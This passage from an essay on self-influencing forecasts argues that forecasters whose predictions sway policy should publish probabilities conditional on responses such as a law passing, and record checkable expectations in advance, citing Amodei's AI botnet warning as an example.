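Most forecasters can ignore their own influence. Suppose the true chance of a disaster would be 60% if a forecaster published a probability of zero, and 58% if they published 100%. The correct forecast is then about 59%, and a forecaster who ignored the effect would be off by about one point. Their influence matters for the few forecasts that governments or leading companies use.

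A forecaster with that much influence should say what response she assumes. "A 40% chance of disaster" is hard to interpret in the first example, because a reader can't tell whether she expects Congress to act. She can instead publish a 60% chance of disaster if no law passes, a 10% chance if one does, and a 40% chance that it passes, along with the overall 40% chance of disaster.

The forecasts for each policy also stay correct however Congress reacts, as long as publication affects the disaster only by making the law more or less likely. "50% if Congress does nothing and 10% if it acts" is correct even with the sharp threshold, where no single published number can be. If the forecast also frightened companies into taking more care, the risk would fall without any law, and the forecasts would no longer be correct. The forecaster would then have to state what she assumes about the companies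 too.

She should also record her reasons before anyone reacts. Suppose Congress passes the law and no disaster follows. She had given that result a 90% chance, while a sceptic who thought the risk was 2% with or without a law had given it 98%, so the result barely helps anyone choose between them. If she had written down which smaller incidents she expected even with the law, the sceptic could check those. Amodei could do this for his botnet warning by listing what outside evaluators should find by September 2027 if the danger is real and companies slow down.

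If a forecaster postpones a predicted date by two years, she can also say how much of the change comes from slower technical progress and how much from policy she now expects. Without that breakdown, an official who sees the new date might conclude that AI is less urgent and drop the policy that led her to postpone it.
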